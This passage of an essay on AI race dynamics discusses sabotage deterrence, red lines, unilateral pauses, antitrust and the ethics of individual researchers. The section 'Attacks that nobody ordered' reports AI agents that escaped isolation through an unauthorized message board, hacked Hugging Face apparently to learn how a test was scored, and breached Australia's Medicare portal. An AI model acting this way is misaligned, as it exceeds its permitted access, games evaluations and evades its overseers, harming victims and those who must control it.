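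Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A country that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined rival would have to spend money on defenses, and might choose less alarming methods if others threatened to sabotage only the most dangerous ones. Those would be real benefits, but they come from slowing a race rather than preventing it.

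A company and its government can also weigh the same threat differently. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100, both to the company and to the country. Sabotage ruins it with probability *q*. There is also a 30 percent chance that the sabotage leads to a conflict that costs the country 100. If the company ignores the cost of the conflict, it expects to gain

100(1 − *q*) − 10

by going ahead, while the government expects

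100(1 − *q*) − 10 − 30

With these illustrative numbers, the company goes ahead if *q* is below 90 percent, and the government wants it to only if *q* is below 60 percent. At 75 percent, the company expects to gain 15 and the government expects to lose 15. The threat then deters the government but not the company, so the outcome depends on which of them decides.

A company can also be easier to deter than its government. If the project were worth only 20 to the company, because customers and the armed forces got most of the benefit, the company would give up once *q* passed 50 percent. Investors might refuse to pay for a data center that a foreign power had threatened to destroy. A threat might therefore work best on the people who finance AI, although the proposal is aimed at governments.

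### Where is the line, and who can see it?

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. They agree that a threat to attack at "AGI" would be too vague. Abecassis thinks their red line comes too late, since a recursion might produce superintelligence before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections leave months or years to respond.

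Companies could also approach another country's red line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. A model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too, whether or not its developers wanted that, and they can't reliably predict by how much. A research manager could therefore cross the line without meaning to and without telling anyone in government.

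Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. But a government can keep its own hackers well away from an uncertain line more easily than it can keep several competing companies away from one. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable", but courts usually decide what such words mean after the fact. Until then, the company that interprets them most permissively has an advantage.

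It is also hard to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate this difficulty. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that a balance of threats stays stable only while AI projects are highly visible and easy to sabotage. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing models but weak enough to let rival states monitor and sabotage projects. AI companies would have to maintain this level of security, and few would willingly leave their secrets within reach of Chinese competitors.

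A foreign intelligence agency that had broken into an American lab might learn of a recursion before the US government did, partly because American agencies face legal limits on spying on American companies. China could then threaten the US government over a project its officials didn't know about, and their honest denial would sound like a lie.

MAIM's proponents hope that threats will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to make the threat. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. This would delay some of the benefits of AI, but governments can count chips and license buildings, so they would have a better chance of complying.

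### Would a government dare to attack?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective, including unmistakable attacks, a clear culprit and near-certain retaliation. They argue that MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the rest. A country might also be too afraid of retaliation to carry out its threat of sabotage. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination later rather than nuclear war now.

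Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by preemption. A state attacks a project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, so it doesn't need to be able to retaliate after being attacked, and nobody needs to prove who did the sabotage. This is a good answer if the aim is only to wreck the project. But they also want states to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. For that to work, the rival must recognize that the failure was sabotage rather than a breakdown, and know who did it and why.

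The political scientist James Fearon questions whether a state would have enough reason to attack. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI won't free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of its weapons at once, using a plan that nobody could test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep command systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. A perfect defense against nuclear attack would also be unachievable.

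If Fearon is right, China could survive an American monopoly on AGI, so it has less reason to risk war over it. His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. He is more worried that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. A threat to bomb a government's data centers would not deter such people.

Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. Even if a disarming attack were impossible, a government that thought its rival would soon be capable of one might strike first. Fearon's reasoning therefore prevents war only if the leaders who would order the strike share it.

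Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash's estimate of the probability near the low end of the range in this literature, and that of Hendrycks and his coauthors near the high end. The newsletter Import AI summed up Burdette and Demelash's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI", and noted that explaining powerful AI to policymakers could therefore raise the risk. MAIM depends on leaders taking superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, and the same fear could lead them to start a war.

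Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that most governments considered training AI legitimate and bombing data centers unacceptable. That norm has weakened. Balents (2026) reports in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and another facility in Bahrain in March 2026, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a target list that named dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms. Amazon had no power to end the war. The attacks show that a state may hold companies and their government jointly responsible, but Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop an AI project.

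American talk of strikes can cause similar confusion. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the Center for a New American Security suggested such strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. A think tank can't carry out strikes or commit the American government to them, but Chinese officials still have to decide whether the proposal reflects what American officials are planning.

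Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes making the AI industry and its supporting systems resilient enough that attacking them achieves little. Companies could do much of this without their government having to restrain them. But Hendrycks and Khoja dispute that being less vulnerable makes a country safer. They warn that a rival could see heavily protected AI projects as a drastic escalation, since it would lose its ability to interfere.

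### Whose promise would count?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could earn some of that trust by promising not to use powerful AI to threaten a rival's survival. Such a promise differs from capability restraint, which would slow or stop the development of the AI.

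They discuss two ways to make such a promise believable. A costly signal is an action that would be expensive for a country that didn't mean what it said, such as a public pledge that would ruin its reputation if it broke it. A foreclosure guarantee makes the threatening action difficult or impossible. Costly signals run into two problems:

- **Power shift.** A penalty that matters today, such as a damaged reputation, may mean little to a country that has gained a decisive strategic advantage.
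- **Type shift.** The people in charge may change, or may want different things once they have the power to get them.

These problems are worst if a rival is certain that the United States will gain such an advantage. In practice the rival will have doubts, so a promise doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose China's leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get one if it is, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use the advantage to destroy their government. Together these imply a 12.5 percent chance that the United States destroys their government this way. A promise that lowered only the chance of the advantage being used against them, to 20 percent, would reduce the total to 5 percent, which might be low enough for them not to start a war.

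An American president commands the armed forces and can promise how they will use AI, but can't bind the next president. Congress can pass a law, but a government with overwhelming power might ignore it. A company can promise that its models will refuse to do certain things. One of Patell and Guest's options is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents in which companies describe how their own models should behave. Delaney considers a stronger version, in which the AI would also block attempts to build a successor without the same rule, but thinks the United States may be unwilling to constrain itself that much.

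None of these people alone can give China the whole assurance. A president's promise about the use of force leaves companies free to keep building. One company's promise covers only its own models, and the government could buy from a competitor or order the company to change its rule. The president and all the leading companies would have to make compatible promises, and China would need a way to check that they kept them. A Chinese official who regards Google DeepMind as an extension of American power would also probably not count its promise as a separate safeguard.

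Even if everyone kept their word, the promises would cover only what Americans chose to do with AI. If American superintelligence escaped human control, it would threaten China regardless of anyone's intentions. A state that fears this outcome would want the United States not to build superintelligence at all.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Wildeford and Delaney also worried about who a country should punish when "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator" attacks it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined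 the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Here the operator was clear, but no person had given an order. Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese AI company instead. Investigators might trace the attack to OpenAI and still not know whether the US government, OpenAI, or nobody had ordered it. Hundreds of agents working together would look like a planned operation. OpenAI's business with the American military would make the government a natural suspect, and a report from an American evaluator might not convince Beijing otherwise.

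MAIM would make the mistake more dangerous, because it leads governments to read small acts of sabotage as messages. China might conclude that the United States had begun to escalate, and respond in kind. American officials who knew of no such operation would then see the response as an unprovoked attack.

Governments may learn to expect accidents. If agents cause nine such break-ins on their own for every one that a government orders, an innocent explanation is correct 90 percent of the time. But a government that did order sabotage could use the same statistics as an excuse. Stray agents could therefore cause more false alarms and also make real sabotage harder to prove.

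Another case shows how slowly the facts can reach a foreign government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

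Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States. A rival that discovered such a breach after three months of silence would probably suspect a cover-up. Under international law, a state generally isn't responsible for what a private company does unless it directed or controlled the company, although it shouldn't knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. To rely on that rule, the US government would have to show that it neither ordered the breach nor knew about it, which would be hard if it had learned of the breach only from the victim.

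A threat of sabotage against the United States would not have prevented these incidents, because the US government didn't order them and the agents weren't weighing the risk of war. OpenAI might have prevented them with better safeguards. The American and Chinese governments now have a dialogue that covers serious AI incidents, but American officials can't use it to explain a stray agent until the company tells them about it.

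## If no AI company can stop alone, what follows?

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies (later 1,386) signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that nobody had the tools to slow the whole frontier at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

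The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. According to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The statement is therefore good evidence of what many senior people believe, but it doesn't show what most employees think.

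The signatories wrote that companies and countries alike face "intense competitive pressure" to keep going if others do. They grouped the two together but claimed only that both are under pressure. Axios made a stronger claim, that no single lab was in a position to slow down alone, as did Leo Gao of OpenAI, a signatory, who wrote that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally". A company or country may be able to stop despite the pressure, and if it is unwilling, it may change its mind.

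### Amodei's essays and what Anthropic did

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And the attack on Hugging Face made him worry that in 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

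1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed the call the same day, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman had already said in July he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. These endorsements show that the companies' leaders were willing to support a slowdown in public, which is much easier than slowing down.

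In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of AI development. One proposed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that this had let Anthropic move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that the delay would continue if he was not satisfied by January.

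Critics thought the waiting period was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used an existing model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Even the longer delay is about a third of a year, while Amodei had hoped for one or two years.

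Amodei's second essay calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. That reason is about states, so it doesn't show that one company couldn't pause. In the same sentence, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By his own account, Anthropic can stop but has decided that it shouldn't.

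### Would stopping ruin the company?

People who say a company can't stop alone often mean it would go out of business. Whether it would depends on what it stops and for how long. A company that stops training new models can still sell the ones it has, and it saves the cost of training. Its customers have little reason to leave until a competitor offers something clearly better.

Suppose a company keeps all its customers for the first three months of a pause and then loses 5 percent of those remaining every month. After six months it has lost 14 percent, which is painful but survivable. After two years it has lost 66 percent, which might well put it out of business if it has huge bills for data centers.

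Companies have survived short stops. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A few months later, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic's suspension is only partial evidence about stopping alone, because the government also made OpenAI delay the full release of a new model during the same period.

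Anthropic's stock market listing probably made it better able to survive a pause. The base offering was worth about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026), and a company doesn't have to repay money it raises by selling new shares. Anthropic had also reported two profitable quarters in a row before the listing. A pause would be much more dangerous for a smaller company that has to raise money every year.

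None of these stops lasted longer than a few months. It is therefore plausible that a stop of several years would ruin a company, but doubtful that one of a few months would.

### Would stopping make anyone safer?

A company could survive a pause and still think it pointless. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that slowing down unilaterally could backfire if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

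Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that a company can afford careful monitoring and delays only if it has a lead over the companies behind it and some power over prices. If the leading companies paused, the others would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI startup, sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent. Scott Alexander has a similar reason for opposing SURA, the view that people, companies and countries should stop even if others don't. He wants to preserve what he calls plan C, which *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes as a plan for careful companies to build dangerous AI with as long a lead as possible and then use that lead to work on safety.

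Decker's argument is about a pause by all the leading companies. If only Anthropic paused, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would benefit first, because they are already close to it. Whether the world became more dangerous would depend on whether those two are more careless than Anthropic, and on whether they would take more or fewer risks with one less competitor. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some reason to expect fewer risks, because in most cases a race in the model is safer with fewer teams.

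A pause could also influence other companies. Amodei says this has often happened with smaller safety measures. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This premise links one company's actions to the industry's. Amodei has seen the effect at work, but he also has an interest in believing in it. The premise is most convincing for practices that require little of a company. A competitor might well publish a risk report to attract a few good researchers, but giving up six months of progress for them would be a much bigger sacrifice.

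### Would investors or directors forbid it?

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, whereas Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for every company, so none would fall behind the others. The Straits Times attributes the gap partly to pressure from investors. But given that difference in scope, Amodei might have chosen the same two figures even if Anthropic had no outside investors.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if they think the directors have failed to do so, but courts give directors wide discretion as long as they are informed and have no conflict of interest. The law therefore allows Anthropic's directors to pause for safety but probably doesn't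 force them to.

Even in an ordinary company, directors can usually justify a pause by arguing that a disaster would hurt the shareholders too. At some companies, outside investors can't outvote the founders. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of them at Google's parent company, Alphabet. If these founders wanted to pause, the other shareholders could complain or sell, but they couldn't replace the board.

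Anthropic's board also has some protection. In 2023, the company announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and gave it the right to choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could still change the arrangement.

Investors without votes still have influence. They can refuse to provide more money, and a falling share price makes it harder to keep employees who are paid partly in shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it was mostly the staff who forced the board to give way. There is little sign so far that Anthropic's investors would revolt over a small delay. On the morning Amodei announced the waiting period and the delay to the next model, the shares were up about 8 percent, at $98.85. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have thought the measures too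 small to matter.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf wrote this in September, two months before the listing. If Anthropic's new shareholders ever prevent it from pausing, that will be partly because Anthropic chose to go public.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving thinks that people who reject a pause by one company are usually rejecting the worst version of it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies to Alexander's essay on SURA with a better version. It works like this:

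1. A leading company announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps also smaller-scale research on capabilities.
2. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. It offers to adapt the definition later as others join.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and to products instead of firing them.
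4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, training resumes.

The fourth step limits the damage that Decker and Alexander worry about. Trailing companies could catch up only while the pause lasted, and the pausing company would still be improving its products and safety research during that time.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a pause lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points if the other companies follow. If they don't, a short pause raises the risk by 1 point, because the company loses part of its lead to less careful competitors. A permanent stop raises it by 5 points. If a failed pause adds *L* points and a successful one removes *G*, pausing lowers the expected risk when the chance that others follow is above

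*L* / (*L* + *G*)

This is 1/11, or about 9 percent, for the short pause and 5/15, or about 33 percent, for the permanent stop. Someone who put the chance at 20 percent should therefore support Irving's pause and oppose a permanent stop.

The condition also changes what other companies stand to gain by continuing. In the earlier example of five companies, each got 0.9 if all stopped, 0.6 if all raced, and 1.2 if it raced while the others stopped. If the other four would resume as soon as they saw one company racing, that company could not keep the 1.2 for long and would effectively be choosing between 0.9 and 0.6. This works only if the companies can see what the others are doing and each believes that the rest would resume.

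Irving argues that a conditional pause isn't always easier for a company to agree to than an unconditional one, even though it promises less. A conditional pause requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and why, and to reason about it in terms of game theory. Companies tend not to act on that kind of evidence. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI then announced a month's delay, for example, Anthropic's managers would have to decide whether OpenAI was following them, fixing a technical problem or waiting them out.

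This is a problem for Irving's own proposal too, since someone has to decide when the pause has failed. A company could make the decision easier by publishing a rule in advance. The rule might say that the company will resume after 90 days unless at least two named competitors have stopped their largest training runs and outside evaluators have confirmed it. The rule would be crude, but managers could apply it without guessing their competitors' motives.

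Anthropic's delay in late 2026 is similar to Irving's pause in that the company put off training a model, moved staff to security and acted without waiting for anyone else. But the delay ends when Amodei is satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety, whatever other companies do, so it gives OpenAI and Google no reason to follow, except perhaps to avoid embarrassment.

### When may competitors agree to slow down?

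The simplest solution to a dilemma among five companies might be for their chief executives to agree to slow down together. This could be illegal in the United States, because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements to limit output are among the most suspect.

An agreement to slow down research can also break the law. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution-control devices, and they settled. AI companies would have a better motive, because they would be trying to prevent a disaster, but that may not be enough. In 1978, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

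Antitrust law allows some safety agreements. Competitors often set technical standards together, and they could probably agree to share information about dangerous behavior in their models. An agreement not to train a larger model before next summer would be much legally riskier. Amodei makes roughly this distinction when he writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. An OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also mentioned antitrust as an obstacle.

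Irving's pause avoids part of the problem because a company can decide by itself to stop training. But the company would have to be careful about how it invited others to join, since American regulators have sometimes treated an invitation to collude as an offense even when nobody accepted it. Asking the government to slow everyone down is safer, because the law protects joint petitions.

Competition law may therefore prevent companies from making an agreement that all of them want, but Congress created this obstacle and could remove it. The law already has some exceptions. Under the Defense Production Act, for instance, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies when national defense requires them, and companies that follow these agreements have a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let suppliers of medical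 equipment coordinate.

### Why a dilemma among companies is a reason for regulation

The premise that no company can stop alone is more an argument for regulation than against it, though people sometimes infer from it that the race is too strong for regulation to work either. As in the example of five companies, a law that binds them all can give each company what it wanted but could not get alone. Governments limit overfishing for the same reason. Each boat catches as much as it can because the others will take whatever it leaves, and a quota lets them all hold back together.

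Regulation also helps with each reason a company might have for not stopping alone. Its domestic competitors would have to slow down too, so it would have less reason to fear losing customers to them. More careless companies would have to obey the same law, so stopping would not simply hand them the lead. And directors who worried about angry investors could tell them that the law left the company no choice.

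Some losses would remain even if every company paused. A company with large debts could fail because it had counted on revenue from better models. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to hopes about AI, so a long halt could hurt millions of people with savings. These losses are a reason for a government to prefer a gradual slowdown or to help with the costs, but they are a separate problem from the dilemma among companies.

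Regulation might also fail for reasons unrelated to whether one company can stop alone. Foreign companies might continue, which makes international agreement important. Congress might not pass any rules, or officials might be unable to tell who was breaking them. Someone who expects failure for one of these reasons needs evidence about foreign companies, legislators or inspectors.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans in Congress, who have followed President Trump's lead. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and want a bill, but Trump may oppose it. A president could veto a law that every AI company supported, and a law could also pass despite the companies' objections.

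People at different levels have been asking one another to act. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the federal government. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to set up a joint pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But state lawmakers can't remove the federal antitrust risk that such a framework might create. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved, which is a sensible way to avoid some of the waiting.

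### The White House accord

The federal government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

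The accord doesn't require any company to slow down, but it could make a later slowdown easier, because companies are more likely to hold back if they can trust the auditors' reports about their competitors. It covers most of the American companies that matter and sets the same dates for all of them, so no company has to go first.

The accord's weakness is that a company can stop complying. Signing it was easy, and hiring an auditor costs little compared with training a frontier model. If an auditor reports in 2027 that a company should delay a model worth billions of dollars, the company will face the same competitive pressure as before, and a voluntary accord gives the government no obvious way to enforce the delay. The administration could threaten to withhold contracts or restrict exports, as it did with models earlier in 2026, but companies would then be responding to the threats more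 than to the accord.

### Who should set the pace?

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and believes Amodei is sincere. But he objects to letting the leaders of AI companies decide how the industry should slow down. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way.

His best argument concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He asks who would pay an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic. If Anthropic's funders pay a salary like those of its engineers, the evaluator depends on them. If the salary is a fifth as large, the evaluator will probably apply for a job at Anthropic before long. Karpf thinks the result would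 look like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose misleading accounts it approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In the September essay, Amodei called on governments to require other companies to accept evaluators, and in November he proposed legislation. According to Stanton, he also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. A law could still be written to suit Anthropic, but that objection is about who influences Congress and applies to every company that lobbies.

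METR's first months with Anthropic give both men some support. In November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on some tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR could publish this even though it might alarm the public and was unflattering to a company that had called for a slowdown. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could check, and it redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

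A government could fix much of this without having to trust Amodei, and it could still use his ideas. The main federal regulator of American banks charges them fees and uses the money to pay its own examiners, who can recommend penalties and don't need a bank's permission to stay. Congress could set up a similar regulator for AI companies, but it would still have to pay enough to attract examiners who could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

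## What should a single researcher conclude from the race?

Researchers at AI companies who fear what they are building often reason that if they don't build it, someone else will. "Someone else" could be a new hire, a rival company or China, and each supports a different conclusion. Even if Chinese companies would carry on after an American ban, an Anthropic researcher wouldn't know whether their manager could replace them.

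### How replaceable is one person?

The usual way to measure the difference a person makes in a job is to subtract what would have happened without them. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient who saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week.

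The same subtraction works for harm. For a researcher at an AI company, the full version is:

difference made = own work − replacement's work + effects on colleagues and the public

In a hypothetical example, two researchers both want AI to advance more slowly, and both work on making models more capable. The figures are invented and show how many days sooner the company's next model arrives because of each person's work.

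| | Ordinary hire | Rare specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Own work | 2 days | 30 days |
| Replacement's work | 1.8 days | 12 days |
| Delay if the researcher leaves | 0.2 days | 18 days |

"Someone else will build it" is 90 percent true of the ordinary hire and 40 percent true of the specialist. When an ordinary hire resigns, the effect on other people can easily matter more than the loss of their work. If resigning in public had a 1 percent chance of leading the company to delay by 100 days, it would add one day to the expected delay, five times as much as the loss of their work would.

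The subtraction is also incomplete if it stops at the first replacement. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this version the "Simple Analysis" and points out that the replacement usually leaves another job, which someone else fills, and so on. Suppose the specialist leaves the field and the replacement comes from a rival, where they were also worth 12 days. The rival fills the gap with a newcomer worth 2. The first company loses 18 days and the rival loses 10, so the industry loses 28. If the specialist moved to the rival instead, the first company would still lose 18 days, but the industry might not slow at all. A researcher who wants to slow AI down, and not just one company, has to consider where they go next.

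The career advice organization 80,000 Hours helped popularize this way of thinking and later decided that it had overstated the point. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable, and suggests asking an employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. It also warns that you would need a much more detailed analysis, of the kind 80,000 Hours had done for doctors, to be confident that you would have little impact.

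For safety researchers, the same subtraction can be a reason to stay. If a specialist in detecting deceptive models leaves and the company hires someone half as good, half of that person's safety work is lost. However, safety work can also make a model easier to sell and so help pay for the next one. A researcher deciding whether to quit should at least start from the work they do every day, because they can't judge its effects just from knowing that there is a race.

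### The harmless torturers

Even if nobody would replace them, one researcher among thousands may seem to make too little difference to matter. Philosophers have argued about this kind of case since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn increases the victim's pain by too little to notice. By the end of the day, every victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns all thousand victims' switches once. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

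Each torturer can now say, "It would make no difference if I stopped." Parfit thought they were all still acting wrongly. One of his suggestions was to ask both what an act does by itself and whether it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tried to reach the same verdict by looking only at the consequences of each act. He started with cases that have a trigger, such as a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 leads the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, or one expected death per chicken bought.

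More generally, suppose that *n* people act, that one of them (nobody knows which) sets off a harm of size *B*, and that together they produce a benefit of *g*. The expected value of each person's act is

(*g* − *B*) / *n*

This is negative whenever the harm is greater than the benefit, so each person has a reason not to act, even though most of them will turn out to have made no difference.

In Kagan's version of the torture case, a thousand people each have a switch, and their one victim can't tell 777 switches from 778. There seems to be no trigger, but Kagan thought there must be triggers here too. The victim reports no pain when all the switches are off and terrible pain when all are on, so at some point one more switch must change the report.

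The philosopher Julia Nefsky, who calls this the Problem of Collective Harm, replied to Kagan the same year. She doubts that there has to be a precise fact about which act makes things worse. Pain might increase the way grains of sand become a heap, without any one grain making the difference. If so, individual acts don't have the small chance of causing a large harm that Kagan uses in his formula. Nye has since defended the appeal to expected consequences and argues that it works even without such precise facts.

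Nefsky also has doubts about cases that do have a trigger. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that she draws on an argument by the philosopher Mark Budolfson about buffers in supply chains. If a shop routinely throws away unsold chickens, one purchase may be much less likely to change its order than the average implies. In later work, such as *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, she develops an alternative view, on which a person can do something toward an outcome without making the difference.

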